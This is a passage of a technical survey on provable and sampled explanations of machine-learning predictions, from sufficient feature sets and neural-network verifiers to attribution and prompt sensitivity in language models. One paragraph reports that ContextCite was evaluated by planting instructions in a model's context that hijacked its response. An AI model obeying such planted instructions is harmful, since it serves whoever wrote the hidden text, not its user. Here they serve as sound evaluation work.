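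The third problem is that a sufficient set fixes exact values. This matters little with yes-or-no features. The student's explanation, "work experience and good grades", covers 4 of the 16 possible applicants. But with continuous features, the region has no volume. The approved loan applicant's sufficient set covers only the point (0.8, 0.5), so it doesn't even guarantee a loan to someone with slightly more of both. For the applicant with income 0.2 and savings 0.1, each sufficient set covers a line across the square, which has no area either. The box from the previous section, with both features at least 0.5, covers 25% of the square and is far more useful. Widening the exact values to intervals, which is also discussed in the next section, combines the two approaches.

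### Accepting a high probability instead of a guarantee

A set can often be much smaller if it only has to make the prediction likely. In *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (2019), Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues study sets that, when fixed, keep the prediction with probability at least δ while the other features take random values. With δ = 1 and yes-or-no features, the prediction is again guaranteed. Shih and colleagues regard Anchors, which uses the same kind of condition, as a probabilistic extension of their prime implicants. For the approved loan applicant, fixing income keeps the approval with probability 0.69, so income alone is enough if δ is 0.65.

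Accepting a probability of at least δ instead of a full guarantee makes the explanation shorter but harder to find. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that deciding whether k features or fewer reach the required probability is NP^PP-complete. Roughly, even after a lucky guess at the right set, a program would still have to count the inputs that keep the prediction. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019) states the result for every δ from ½ up to, but not including, 1. Computer scientists believe the probabilistic problem is harder than the Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem of finding a small set with a full guarantee, because one counterexample refutes a guarantee, while a probability just below δ looks almost the same as one just above it.

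Sampling can replace the counting if a small error is acceptable, so that a set with a probability slightly below δ may be accepted or rejected. Choosing a small set remains hard, because unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can always find a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest, where d is the number of features and α is any number above 0. Returning all the features is already within a factor of d, so a fast algorithm can guarantee little better in the worst case. *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) shows that the problem is easier for decision trees, where it falls to NP because a program can count the inputs along each path.

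The deletion algorithm also loses its guarantee. Consider an applicant with an income of 0.26 and savings of 1, whose score of 0.26 is just enough for approval. If both features are random, the bank approves about 40% of applicants. If we fix income at 0.26, approval requires savings of at least 0.96, and its probability falls to 4%. Fixing a feature can therefore make the prediction less likely, so a set may fail the test even though a smaller set inside it passes. A single pass that frees one feature at a time can therefore stop too early and return a set with unnecessary features.

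## From 2023: proofs for larger neural networks and for continuous regions

The guarantees in the previous section cover every possible input, and in 2022 solvers could provide them only for neural networks with a few tens of neurons. Researchers have since handled much larger networks by proving a weaker guarantee that holds only for inputs near the case being explained. Others have extended the proofs from exact feature values to ranges, or to regions with sloping sides.

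### A guarantee that holds near the case

In *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, Huang and Marques-Silva add a distance to the definition of a sufficient set. If x is the case, f the model and ε the chosen distance, a set of features X guarantees the prediction within ε if

for every input z: if z has the case's values for all features in X, and z is at most ε away from x, then f(z) = f(x)

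X is a sufficient set if this stops being true when we remove any feature from it. For the loan applicant with income 0.8 and savings 0.5, the answer depends on how far each feature can move:

| Each feature can move by | Lowest score if both move | If only savings move | If only income moves | Sufficient sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.350 | the empty set |
| 0.15 | 0.228 | 0.280 | 0.325 | income alone, or savings alone |
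| 0.20 | 0.180 | 0.240 | 0.300 | savings alone |
| 0.35 | 0.068 | 0.120 | 0.225 | income and savings together |

The bank approves scores of 0.25 or more, so at a distance of 0.10 no change can lose the applicant the loan, and neither feature needs to stay fixed. Izza and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand*, point out that the empty set is then the only sufficient set, and that no contrastive set exists. At 0.15, fixing either feature is enough. At 0.20, only fixing savings is enough, because a fall of 0.20 in savings alone loses the loan. Above 0.30, both features have to stay fixed.

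This answers one complaint about the older definition, that it gave every approved applicant the same explanation. An applicant who barely qualifies now needs features held fixed at a much smaller distance than an applicant with the maximum of both.

The number of sufficient sets can fall as the distance grows. The loan model has two at a distance of 0.15 and one at 0.20. Huang and Marques-Silva state that the number never falls, but they prove only that if changing a group of features can alter the prediction within a small distance, it can also do so within a larger one.

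The deletion algorithm frees one feature at a time and checks whether the prediction can now change. The distance limit helps in practice because security researchers had already built verifiers that do this check within a given distance. Any such verifier can therefore produce explanations if it lets the user fix some features, reports only genuine counterexamples, and never misses one. If the verifier runs out of time on a feature, the algorithm keeps that feature fixed. The resulting set still guarantees the prediction but may contain unnecessary features. The hitting-set link between sufficient and contrastive sets still holds with a distance limit.

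Huang and Marques-Silva ran their test with the Marabou verifier on 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with 300 ReLUs. These networks were more than ten times the size that earlier methods could explain. Each explanation took only five queries because the method makes one query per input and these networks have five inputs, whereas an image with hundreds of pixels would need hundreds of queries.

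Contrastive sets can be quicker to find. Izza and Marques-Silva begin with one query in which every feature is free to change. If the verifier returns a counterexample, the features that changed in it must include a contrastive set, so they only need to search among those features.

### Who should choose the distance?

The distance largely determines the explanation, so a bank could choose among three true explanations by changing the distance. It could choose 0.15 to draw attention away from savings, and report that income alone guarantees the loan. It could choose 0.20 to play down income, or 0.10 to tell the applicant that neither feature needs to stay the same.

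Huang and Marques-Silva leave the choice of distance to the user, who might base it on how many inputs the explanation should cover or how much robustness they want. Researchers often choose it for convenience. For instance, *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) uses the distances from an earlier paper to allow comparison with its results. That is sensible for a benchmark, but a user has no reason to care about those distances.

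The person who relies on the explanation usually knows best which changes are realistic. An applicant who expects to spend up to 0.2 of their savings needs a guarantee that covers at least that change. A bank worried about errors in its records should use the typical size of those errors as the distance. If the bank chooses the distance for the applicant, it should at least state it.

Reporting the distances at which the answer changes would be better still. For this applicant, changing both features together can first lose the loan at 0.128, changing savings alone at 0.1875, and changing income alone at 0.30. These three distances are more informative than any one sufficient set. With hundreds of features, there would be far too many distances to report, and finding them would take many more queries.

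### How a verifier reaches a proof

A verifier cannot test every input within the distance, so it uses bounds. The bank from an earlier section scores applicants by the smaller of their two features, income and savings, which a network can compute as income − ReLU(income − savings). If each feature can move by up to 0.24, income lies between 0.56 and 1 and savings lie between 0.26 and 0.74.

The verifier first replaces the ReLU with a straight line that is never below it. The calculation is then easy, and it shows that the score is at least 0.17. That isn't enough to prove approval, so the verifier splits the problem in two:

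- If the ReLU is off, the score equals income, which is at least 0.56.
- If the ReLU is on, the score equals savings, which are at least 0.26.

Both numbers are above 0.25, so the bank approves every applicant in this range. The first bound was too low only because the straight line approximated the ReLU crudely.

This procedure is called branch and bound. While splitting the problem, the verifier also searches for a counterexample, which would disprove the claim. A network with many ReLUs may need exponentially many splits, so users set a time limit.

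VeriX, which Wu and colleagues published in 2023, uses a verifier to explain how a network classifies pictures, freeing one pixel at a time. Their VeriX+ (2024) tries to free many pixels with one query. If the verifier proves that this is safe, VeriX+ frees them all. Otherwise it splits the group in half and tries each half. It also orders the pixels better. In a later test on a small traffic-sign network, its order left 357 pixels fixed on average, compared with 737 for VeriX's order.

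### When the verifier runs out of time

De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, introduce both a faster algorithm, FaVeX, and a new kind of explanation. The algorithm exploits the fact that successive queries are nearly identical, since each usually frees just one more feature. It has three main improvements:

- It starts from the splits that the verifier made in the previous query.
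- It looks for a counterexample near the previous query's closest miss, changing only the newly freed feature.
- It begins by freeing groups of features, as VeriX+ does, but switches to single features once a query about one feature fails.

They measured how much each change helped on a traffic-sign network with 100 ReLUs. These are average times for 100 pictures, all with the same verifier:

| Method | Seconds per picture |
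|---|---|
| One pixel at a time, as in VeriX | 688 |
| Groups of pixels, as in VeriX+ | 477 |
| Groups, reusing earlier splits | 275 |
| The same, with the search near the last miss | 55 |
| FaVeX, with all three changes | 30 |

FaVeX was about 16 times as fast as the VeriX+ approach, and its explanations were practically the same size. Most of the speedup came from finding counterexamples sooner. The advantage shrank on much larger networks, where reusing splits no longer helped, probably because a decision about one ReLU among hundreds of thousands rarely affects the next query.

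The new kind of explanation deals with the queries that the verifier can't settle. The usual approach treats a feature that caused a timeout as if it had to stay fixed, but De Palma and colleagues sort the features into three groups. *Invariant* features can all vary at the same time without changing the prediction. For a *counterfactual* feature, the verifier has found an input that changes the prediction. The remaining features are *unknown*.

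The important difference from the usual approach is that unknown features stay free in later queries. In an example with nine medical measurements, the verifier proves that the first five can move, finds a counterexample for the sixth, and runs out of time on the seventh. The usual approach then fixes the seventh, and the verifier proves that the eighth can move but runs out of time on the ninth. If the seventh stays free, the verifier has more inputs to search and finds counterexamples for both the eighth and the ninth.

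This made a large difference for a network with 230,000 ReLUs, of a type that researchers train specifically to make its robustness easier to prove. De Palma and colleagues used FaVeX for both kinds of explanation, with a limit of 60 seconds per query. The results are averages over three handwritten digits (MNIST) and three colour photographs (CIFAR-10):

| Pictures | Kind of explanation | Pixels in the explanation | Counterfactual | Unknown | Hours per picture |
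|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | standard | 452 | 0 | 452 | 4.0 |
| Digits | new | 457 | 207 | 249 | 1.2 |
| Photographs | standard | 731 | 0 | 731 | 7.1 |
| Photographs | new | 733 | 467 | 266 | 1.8 |

Computing a standard explanation took seven hours and produced no counterexamples, so nobody could tell which of its 731 pixels mattered. The new kind took less than two hours to compute and included counterexamples for 467 pixels. For one digit, the counterfactual pixels marked where extra ink would turn it into a different digit.

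However, a counterfactual feature doesn't always have to stay fixed, because its counterexample may depend on also moving an unknown feature, which the explanation keeps fixed. In the example with nine measurements, the new explanation includes the eighth feature, although the verifier had already proved that it could move together with the first five. The definition by De Palma and colleagues is supposed to exclude such features, so their example does not satisfy it. The guarantee for the invariant features is unaffected.

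Even with these improvements, the explanation of a small photograph covers about 70% of its pixels. De Palma and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are small compared with those in many real applications.

### Freeing many features with one calculation

A verifier may prove that two features are each safe to free alone even though freeing both is unsafe, as with the loan applicant's income and savings at a distance of 0.15. VeriX and its successors therefore have to choose an order in which to check features. Boumazouza and colleagues consider this circular, because choosing a good order requires knowing which features matter, which is what the explanation is meant to reveal.

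Their method, FAME, looks at the verifier's bounds as well as its final answer. The bounds show how much of the margin each feature could use up. For the loan model, the following line is never above the true score when each feature moves by at most 0.15:

0.35 × income + 0.65 × savings − 0.2275

At the applicant's own values this gives 0.3775, which is 0.1275 above the threshold. If income falls by 0.15, the line drops by 0.35 × 0.15 = 0.0525. If savings fall by 0.15, it drops by 0.0975. Each drop alone is less than 0.1275, but together they total 0.15, which is more. FAME could therefore free either feature but not both, which is correct.

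FAME adds up the worst drop for every feature in a group. If the total is no larger than the margin, the whole group is safe to free. Boumazouza and colleagues call this a batch certificate. Finding the largest such group is a knapsack problem, in which one packs as many items as possible without exceeding a weight limit. With only two classes, taking the features in order from the smallest drop solves it. With more classes, each rival class has its own limit and the problem becomes NP-hard, so FAME uses a quick approximation that repeatedly picks the feature least likely to exceed any limit. In a single round, the approximation was about 9 to 13 times as fast as an exact solver and freed at most about nine fewer pixels on average.

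Bounds are usually loose when every feature can move at once. FAME therefore calculates them for regions in which at most m features can move, tries different values of m, and frees the largest group of features it can certify. It repeats this with recalculated bounds until it finds no more groups, then tests the remaining features with smaller queries. To get a set with no unnecessary features, one can finish with VeriX+, which uses an exact verifier.

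Boumazouza and colleagues compared the methods on digits and traffic signs, with distances of 0.05 and 0.01. They left out pictures whose prediction was already stable at that distance, since those need no fixed pixels.

| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 pixels, 14 s | 225 pixels, 9 s | 224 pixels, 14 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 pixels, 57 s | 122 pixels, 6 s | 114 pixels, 34 s |
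| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 pixels, 56 s | 333 pixels, 5 s | 333 pixels, 9 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 pixels, 185 s | 322 pixels, 7 s | 322 pixels, 138 s |

FAME was faster on all four networks, by a factor of 25 on the last one. Its explanations were smaller on all but the third network, where they were larger, although the paper describes them as consistently smaller. No feature can be removed from a VeriX+ explanation, but that explanation isn't necessarily the smallest one possible. FAME frees the pixels in a different order, so it can find a smaller one on its own.

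Boumazouza and colleagues also used FAME on a small residual network, a deeper design that exact methods can't yet handle. The earlier method EVA combined formal bounds with statistics, but they note that such hybrids often lose the mathematical properties that make the explanation a guarantee.

### Models that are easier to explain by design

None of these methods finds the smallest sufficient set, which can take an exponential number of queries in an ordinary network. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, show that it becomes feasible in a network with a simpler structure. A neural additive model has a separate small network for each feature and adds up their outputs:

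score = constant + f₁(feature 1) + f₂(feature 2) + …

For each feature, a verifier estimates how far that feature's term can fall within the chosen distance. The features whose terms can fall furthest are the most important to fix. If fixing a set of features guarantees the prediction, swapping one of them for a more important feature can't break the guarantee. The smallest set therefore consists of the most important features, and only its size remains to be found.

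The loan model multiplies its features, but taking logarithms makes its decision rule additive. The bank approves a loan when log(income) + log(savings) is at least log(0.25). This applicant exceeds that threshold by 0.47. At a distance of 0.20, income can reduce this margin by up to 0.29 and savings by up to 0.51. Their total exceeds the margin, so we fix savings first. The remaining 0.29 from income is less than the margin, so savings alone is the smallest sufficient set, as in the table above.

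Bassan and colleagues' method first examines each feature's network separately and in parallel. It then finds the right number of features by binary search, using a logarithmic number of queries. The method solves a harder problem than existing algorithms that only remove unnecessary features, but it was faster and its sets were smaller.

People often interpret an additive model by plotting each feature's term at sampled points. Bassan and colleagues warn that this can mislead, because the samples may miss a sharp dip. In one of their examples, a user would wrongly conclude that a single feature guarantees a positive prediction, because the samples miss a dip in another feature's term that is deep enough to reverse the prediction.

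Purely additive models can't represent interactions between features, which may make them less accurate. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) considers models with terms that depend on several features at once. It proves that finding the smallest set is Σ₂ᵖ-hard for these models, even if no term involves more than some fixed number of features. In the worst case, the problem is therefore as hard as it is for a general network.

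They describe two ways around this. If few of the terms overlap, an exact solution is still feasible. Otherwise one can ask for a stronger guarantee that is easier to check. In their example, three yes-or-no features have the values 1, 0 and 1. One term depends on the first two features and another on the last two. We fix the first and third features and let the second vary:

| Second feature | First term | Second term | Score |
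|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | −2 | 1 |

The score is positive either way, so the two fixed features are enough. Under the stronger requirement, each term can use its own value for the second feature, even though no real input could have both values. The worst total is then −2 − 2 = −4, so the set fails. Any set that passes the stronger test also passes the ordinary one, so the explanation is still sufficient but may contain more features than it needs. In tests on nine datasets, Refaeli and colleagues still found much smaller sets than the standard algorithm did, and the models they explained were considerably more accurate than purely additive ones.

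### From exact values to ranges

All the sets so far fix some features at exact values. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2023) widens those values to ranges or lists of allowed categories and proves that the prediction stays the same throughout.

Their main example is a formula for students' grades. The final score is the larger of two numbers. One is 0.3 times the quiz mark plus 0.6 times the exam mark plus 0.1 times the homework mark. The other is the mark for an optional research project. A score from 7 up to just below 9 earns a B. One student has 5 for the quiz, 10 for the exam, 5 for homework and 8 for the project, and gets a B. A sufficient set for this grade is "quiz 5 and project 8". The inflated version is

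quiz from 0 to 6.6, and project from 7 to 8.8

A project mark of at least 7 guarantees a B or better, even if the exam mark is 0. A quiz mark of at most 6.6 rules out an A, because even perfect marks for the exam and homework would bring the first number only to 8.98.

Izza and colleagues find the ranges by taking the features of a sufficient set one at a time. They raise a feature's upper limit in small steps, using the solver after each step to check whether the prediction still holds for the whole range. When it doesn't, they return to the previous limit. They then move the lower limit down in the same way and go on to the next feature.

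For the loan applicant, the result is one of two boxes seen earlier, depending on the order of the features. If income goes first, both features must be at least 0.5, and the box covers 25% of the square. If savings go first, they can fall to 0.3125, but the box covers only 14%. Unlike the sampled boxes, both are proved to be stable.

Small steps require many queries, while large ones leave out part of the safe range. With steps of 0.2, for example, the lower limit for income would stop at 0.6, because the next step would go past 0.5. The Onestep method in *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (Rocha Filho, Rocha Neto and Rocha, 2026) instead finds each limit directly by solving an optimisation problem.

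Onestep still lets the first feature use most of the available room. The other method, Twostep, limits some of the early expansion so that later features can expand too. Suppose savings go first but can move only half of the available distance, from 0.5 to 0.406. Income can then fall to 0.615, and the box covers 23% of the square instead of 14%. In tests on 12 datasets, with small neural networks and linear classifiers, Twostep's explanations covered up to 73% more cases on average than Onestep's and took about 56% longer to compute. But the limit doesn't always help. If income goes first in the loan model, Onestep already finds the largest box.

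### Relations between features, taken from a proof

A box can't follow a sloping boundary. Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025), in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, obtain regions with sloping sides from the proof itself, using a technique from logic called Craig interpolation. It starts from two statements that can't both be true:

- A: the input has exactly the values of this case.
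- B: the network gives the input a different class.

A solver proves that A and B contradict each other. From the proof, it can extract a third statement, the interpolant, which follows from A, contradicts B, and contains only the features, which A and B share. The interpolant is true of the case because it follows from A, and every input that satisfies it gets the same class because it contradicts B. It therefore describes a stable region.

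Suppose the bank added income and savings and approved totals of 1 or more. A is the statement that income is 0.8 and savings are 0.5, and B is the statement that the total is below 1. The solver adds the two values in A and gets 1.3, which contradicts B. One interpolant is "income + savings is at least 1.3", which keeps only the part of A that the proof used. Another is "income + savings is at least 1", which is the negation of B. It covers every approved applicant, which is half of the square, whereas a box containing only approved applicants can cover at most a quarter.

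For real networks the regions are more complicated. Labbaf and colleagues trained a network with 50 hidden neurons to classify patients' risk of a heart attack from 13 measurements, using data on 303 people. They compared three kinds of explanation:

| Explanation | Features no longer fixed at one value | Solver queries | Seconds per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient set | 38% | 13 | 0.08 |
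| Ranges | 79% | 40 | 0.53 |
| Interpolant | 100% | 1 | 0.04 |

One query was enough because the interpolant comes directly from the proof of this patient's classification. The method can also describe how chosen features, such as age and cholesterol, jointly affect the prediction. In one plot, the resulting polygon closely follows the network's boundary.

The first column of figures shows how many features can vary, but not by how much. When Labbaf and colleagues checked whether the interpolant's region contained the region made of ranges, they typically found that neither contained the other. They also strictly limited the number of attempts to widen each range, so more attempts might have produced wider ranges.

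The average interpolant consisted of 51 inequalities, too many for a doctor to read as an explanation. Removing every unnecessary inequality left about four, but increased the time per patient from 0.04 to 17 seconds.

That simplification failed on pictures. For a digit network with 784 inputs and 200 hidden neurons, an interpolant took about 10 seconds to compute and contained 209 inequalities. Attempts to shorten it exceeded the two-hour limit for a set of 50 pictures. The size and usefulness of the result depended heavily on the interpolation algorithm. The most conservative algorithm fixed every pixel, so its region contained only the original picture, while the least conservative produced more than 67,000 inequalities. The method therefore scales better for computing regions than for explaining them to people.

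### Guarantees about confidence

The model's confidence in a class can fall sharply even when the class is proven to stay the same. Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *Beyond Explaining Predictions*, define an explanation's minimum confidence threshold as the model's lowest confidence in the class across all inputs the explanation covers. The user can then ask for a sufficient set that keeps this threshold above a chosen level.

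We can treat the loan score as a measure of confidence. The applicant's score is 0.40. Within a distance of 0.15, fixing income guarantees a score of at least 0.28, and fixing savings guarantees at least 0.325. Fixing either feature guarantees approval, but only fixing savings guarantees a score of at least 0.30. To guarantee at least 0.35, the bank would have to fix both.

Chagas and colleagues applied the idea to boosted trees that choose between two classes. Ordinary sufficient sets often guaranteed much less confidence than the model had in the original case. Requiring more confidence made the sets only slightly larger, which seems worthwhile if someone intends to act on the prediction.

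### Guarantees against one particular mistake

A car's network may do more harm by mistaking a stop sign for a 60 km/h speed limit than for a "no passing" sign. Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, let the user specify which mistake matters. Standard methods have to rule out a change to any other class, so the nearest class often determines the result, even if mistaking the input for that class would be harmless.

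The ViTaX method ranks the features by how strongly they could push the prediction towards the named class. It then uses a verifier in a binary search to find how many of the top-ranked features can change by ε without that class's score reaching the original class's score. In an example with 16 features, the search tests all 16, then the top eight, four, six and five. Only the top four and the top five are safe to change, so the explanation consists of the top five. For a picture with 784 pixels, the search needs only about ten queries.

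The result is a proven "even if" statement, such as "even if these five features change by up to ε, the network will still rank 'stop' above '60 km/h'". The listed features vary while the others stay fixed, which is the reverse of a sufficient set. A long list is therefore reassuring, whereas a long sufficient set means that the prediction depends on many features.

Wang and colleagues tested ViTaX on digits, letters, traffic signs and a system that steers taxiing aircraft, and report that its explanations were over 30% more faithful than those of existing methods. The proof covers only changes to the listed features, so a small change to another feature could still make the network classify the stop sign as a speed limit. The verifier also compares only those two classes, so the network could classify the sign as "no passing" without violating the guarantee.

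## From 2023: sensitivity and stability in language models

The proofs in the previous section need numeric features that can change by a chosen amount. But a language model's input is a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and there is no halfway point between the tokens "good" and "bad". The model turns each token into a list of numbers, so a program can still compute a gradient, but a small change to those numbers usually gives a list that doesn't represent any token.

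Researchers therefore delete a word, sentence or passage, mask it with a placeholder, or reword the prompt without changing its meaning. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Masking "never" makes a classifier rate the review as negative. Deleting "fails" leaves the ungrammatical "Her acting never to impress", and the model's reaction to it may reveal little about how it handles ordinary reviews. Paraphrases are more natural, but someone has to check that they mean the same thing.

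"The same answer" also needs a definition. If the model picks from fixed labels, we can compare the labels or their probabilities. If it writes free text, the usual method is to calculate how likely the model is to write exactly the original answer after the change. This probability is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so it can reveal small effects. But it depends on wording as well as meaning. A change that made the model write "It's Paris" instead of "Paris" would lower the probability without changing the answer. Alternatively, we can compare meanings, for example by asking a second model whether two answers agree, but the second model can make mistakes.

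### Removing sentences at random

Suppose a language model answers a question using a long article. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, want to know which sentences of the article led to the answer. Their method has four steps:

1. Remove a random half of the sentences, on average, by tossing a coin for each.
2. Calculate the probability p that the model would write its original answer from what is left. This takes one run.
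3. Convert p to log(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value. A linear formula fits this better than a probability, which has to stay between 0 and 1.
4. After repeating this with different random removals, fit a linear formula that predicts the result from which sentences were present.

Each sentence's weight in the formula is its attribution. The fitting method, LASSO, penalises large weights and sets most weights to exactly zero. This suits the problem because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences, and it lets the method work with few runs. In one example, 32 runs were enough for an article of 98 sentences. Two sentences were mainly responsible for the answer, and the effect of removing both was about the sum of the effects of removing each alone.

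Removing one sentence at a time would have taken 98 runs, and it can miss sentences that repeat each other. If two sentences both contain the answer, removing either one alone changes little, but random removal sometimes deletes both. *AttriBoT* (2024) still removes one sentence at a time but uses less computation, for example by running a smaller model in place of the original. Smaller substitutes produce attributions that match the original model's less closely.

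Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two small language models and three datasets, with up to 1,000 examples from each. They removed the highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. They also checked whether the scores predicted the effects of new random removals. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat scores based on removing single sentences, text similarity, gradients, and attention weights, which control how much the model draws on each token. More runs, up to 256, could improve it further. Attention weights did almost as well as ContextCite for one model but poorly for the other.

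In the most convincing test, the researchers knew the right answer because they had planted instructions in the context that hijacked the model's response. ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

A high score means that a sentence caused the model's statement, but the sentence may not support it. If the model misreads a sentence and writes something false, that sentence should still score highly. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used the scores to check statements by showing the model only the highest-scoring sentences and asking whether its statement followed from them. The model was much better at detecting its own wrong answers this way than when it had the whole context.

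### Words that matter together

A linear formula can't represent the meaning of "never fails", which comes from the two words together. According to Kang and colleagues, linear methods give both words positive scores, as if each were positive on its own.

The loan model has the same problem. Suppose we toss a coin for each of the applicant's features and set the feature to 0 on tails. The score is 0.40 if both features are kept and 0 otherwise. The best linear formula is −0.1, plus 0.2 if income is kept, plus 0.2 if savings are kept. It predicts 0.3 when both are kept and explains two thirds of the variance, with the interaction accounting for the rest.

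SPEX estimates such interactions for long texts by applying Sobol's decomposition to words that are either present or absent. This is difficult because the decomposition has a term for every group of words, and 100 words form over 79 million groups of up to five.

Kang and colleagues assume that only a few terms are large, and find them with a technique that engineers use to repair garbled messages. They run the model on 256 carefully chosen masks and combine the outputs into 256 totals, each mixing many terms. Because large terms are rare, few totals contain more than one. They then shift all the masks in a known pattern and rerun the model after each shift. A shift either flips the sign of a large term or leaves it unchanged, depending on which words the term involves. The sequence of signs therefore identifies those words, and an error-correcting code fixes signs that the smaller terms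 have distorted.

The procedure uses three sets of masks and dozens of shifts. For a text of 37 to 92 words this comes to 3 × 256 × 36 = 27,648 runs, and for one of about 1,000 to 2,000 words it comes to 43,008. These are some of the results, where 1 would mean that the formula predicts the model's output perfectly for new random masks and 0 that it does no better than the average output:

| Task | Length | LIME (linear) | SPEX |
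|---|---|---|---|
| Rating film reviews | 64–127 words | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| Rating film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Answering from a paragraph | 512–1,023 words | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Answering from several articles | 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | 0.63 |

SPEX was better in every row, but on the question-answering tasks it left more than a third of the variance unexplained. SHAP often scored below zero, but it isn't meant to predict other outputs. The scores were measured on texts with about half of their words or sentences masked, so a high score doesn't guarantee good predictions for the small edits a person might make.

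Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced the number of runs about tenfold. They noticed that large interactions are usually hierarchical, meaning that if a group of three words has a large term, most of the pairs within it do too. Boosted trees are good at learning this pattern, so ProxySPEX trains them to predict the model's output from random masks and then extracts the interactions from the trees. About 200 terms are enough. The experiments used roughly 1,300 to 5,300 runs for 100 features. With so few runs, ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more accurate than a linear formula, while SPEX was often no better than one.

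Interactions can help diagnose a model's mistakes. Kang and colleagues changed the trolley problem so that the trolley is heading away from the five people, and pulling the lever might strain a muscle. GPT-4o mini wrongly rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the error to the word "trolley". SPEX found a harmful interaction between both uses of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". This interaction suggests, but doesn't prove on its own, that the model was answering the familiar version of the puzzle.

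### What a guarantee for an attribution covers

People often shorten an attribution to a list of the most important features, such as the top quarter of the words. If those words explain the prediction, showing the model a few more shouldn't change it. Xue, Alur and Wong (2023) set out to prove this for a given list in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*.

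They replace the classifier with a smoothed version, which averages its outputs over many random masks. Each mask keeps a feature with probability λ. Revealing one more word can only affect the masks that keep it, so no class probability can change by more than λ. The leading class can lose λ while its closest rival gains λ, which narrows the gap between them by at most 2λ. The prediction therefore stays the same if the number of added words is below

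(probability of the leading class − probability of the next) / 2λ

For example, if the smoothed classifier gives 0.9 to "positive" and 0.1 to "negative" when it sees only the listed words, and λ is 1/8, the limit is 0.8 / 0.25 = 3.2. Revealing any three more words then won't change the class. Xue and colleagues also found a way to compute the average exactly with just 64 masks, so the guarantee is proven rather than estimated.

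However, the guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, which may decide differently from the original. With λ = 1/2, the loan applicant keeps both features in only a quarter of the masks, so a smoothed version of the bank's decision would refuse the loan. A larger λ would change the decision less, but guaranteeing stability when even one feature is added requires λ to be at most 1/2. In experiments, stronger smoothing made classifiers less accurate, although transformers, including one that rated tweets, lost less accuracy than an older image network. In tests on images, searches for counterexamples suggested that predictions often stayed stable with many more added features than the proofs covered.

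Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, no longer require that every addition of features leave the prediction unchanged. They instead measure the stability rate, which is the probability that revealing a random set of up to r more features leaves the prediction the same. They estimate it by running the original model on random sets and counting how often the class stays the same. With 738 runs, they can be 95% confident that the estimate is within 0.05 of the true rate, however long the text is. In an example on the researchers' blog, DebugML, SHAP and LIME gave similar-looking explanations of one picture, but when up to two features were added, the stability rate was 0.76 for SHAP's explanation and 0.37 for LIME's. For the language model RoBERTa, the rates for different explanation methods were much harder to tell apart.

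Jin and colleagues also propose "certifying" that every addition is safe by testing random ones. As with the sampled boxes in an earlier section, this can miss exceptions. After 59 successful tests, for example, we can be 95% confident only that fewer than 5% of additions would change the prediction.

Both guarantees are narrower than those for sufficient sets. They cover revealing more of the text's original words but not replacing any, so they wouldn't apply if someone changed "never" to "always". They also compare against the class the model predicts from the listed words alone, so a list can be stable under small additions even when the model assigns the full text a different class.

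### How much does the wording of a prompt matter?

Users phrase the same request in different ways, though they rarely mask words. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar and colleagues measured the effect of formatting, such as separators and capital letters. The accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites their figures for GPT-3.5, whose accuracy varied by up to 56 points on one task but by a median of 6.4 points over 53 tasks. Sensitivity to formatting persisted with larger models, more worked examples in the prompt and training to follow instructions. Rewording has similar effects. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 study of 20 models in which paraphrases changed both the scores and which model scored highest.

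Some of this variation came from the scoring. A script that looks for "Answer: B" will mark "I'd choose B" as wrong even when B is correct. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) replaced such scripts with a language model that judged the answers, and most of the sensitivity disappeared. Well-designed scripts had the same effect.

Scoring errors probably explain some extreme figures from 2026 as well. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) measured the gap in accuracy between the best and worst prompts for ten small models. On a task with two possible answers, positive or negative, the gap was 2.8 percentage points for one model with 3 billion parameters and 91.6 for one with 7 billion. The larger model's accuracy on its worst prompt was therefore at most 8.4%, when guessing would give about 50%. A model confused by the prompt would not do so badly, so the scoring program probably failed to recognise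 its answers.

The evidence on stronger models is mixed:

- *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) gave GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,037 questions from law school admission tests with three different prompts. Every score was between 97.8% and 98.8%.
- *Brittlebench* (2026) found that changes that preserve the meaning could lower average performance by up to about 21%. Claude Opus 4.5 lost roughly 2% on a general knowledge test from typing errors alone.
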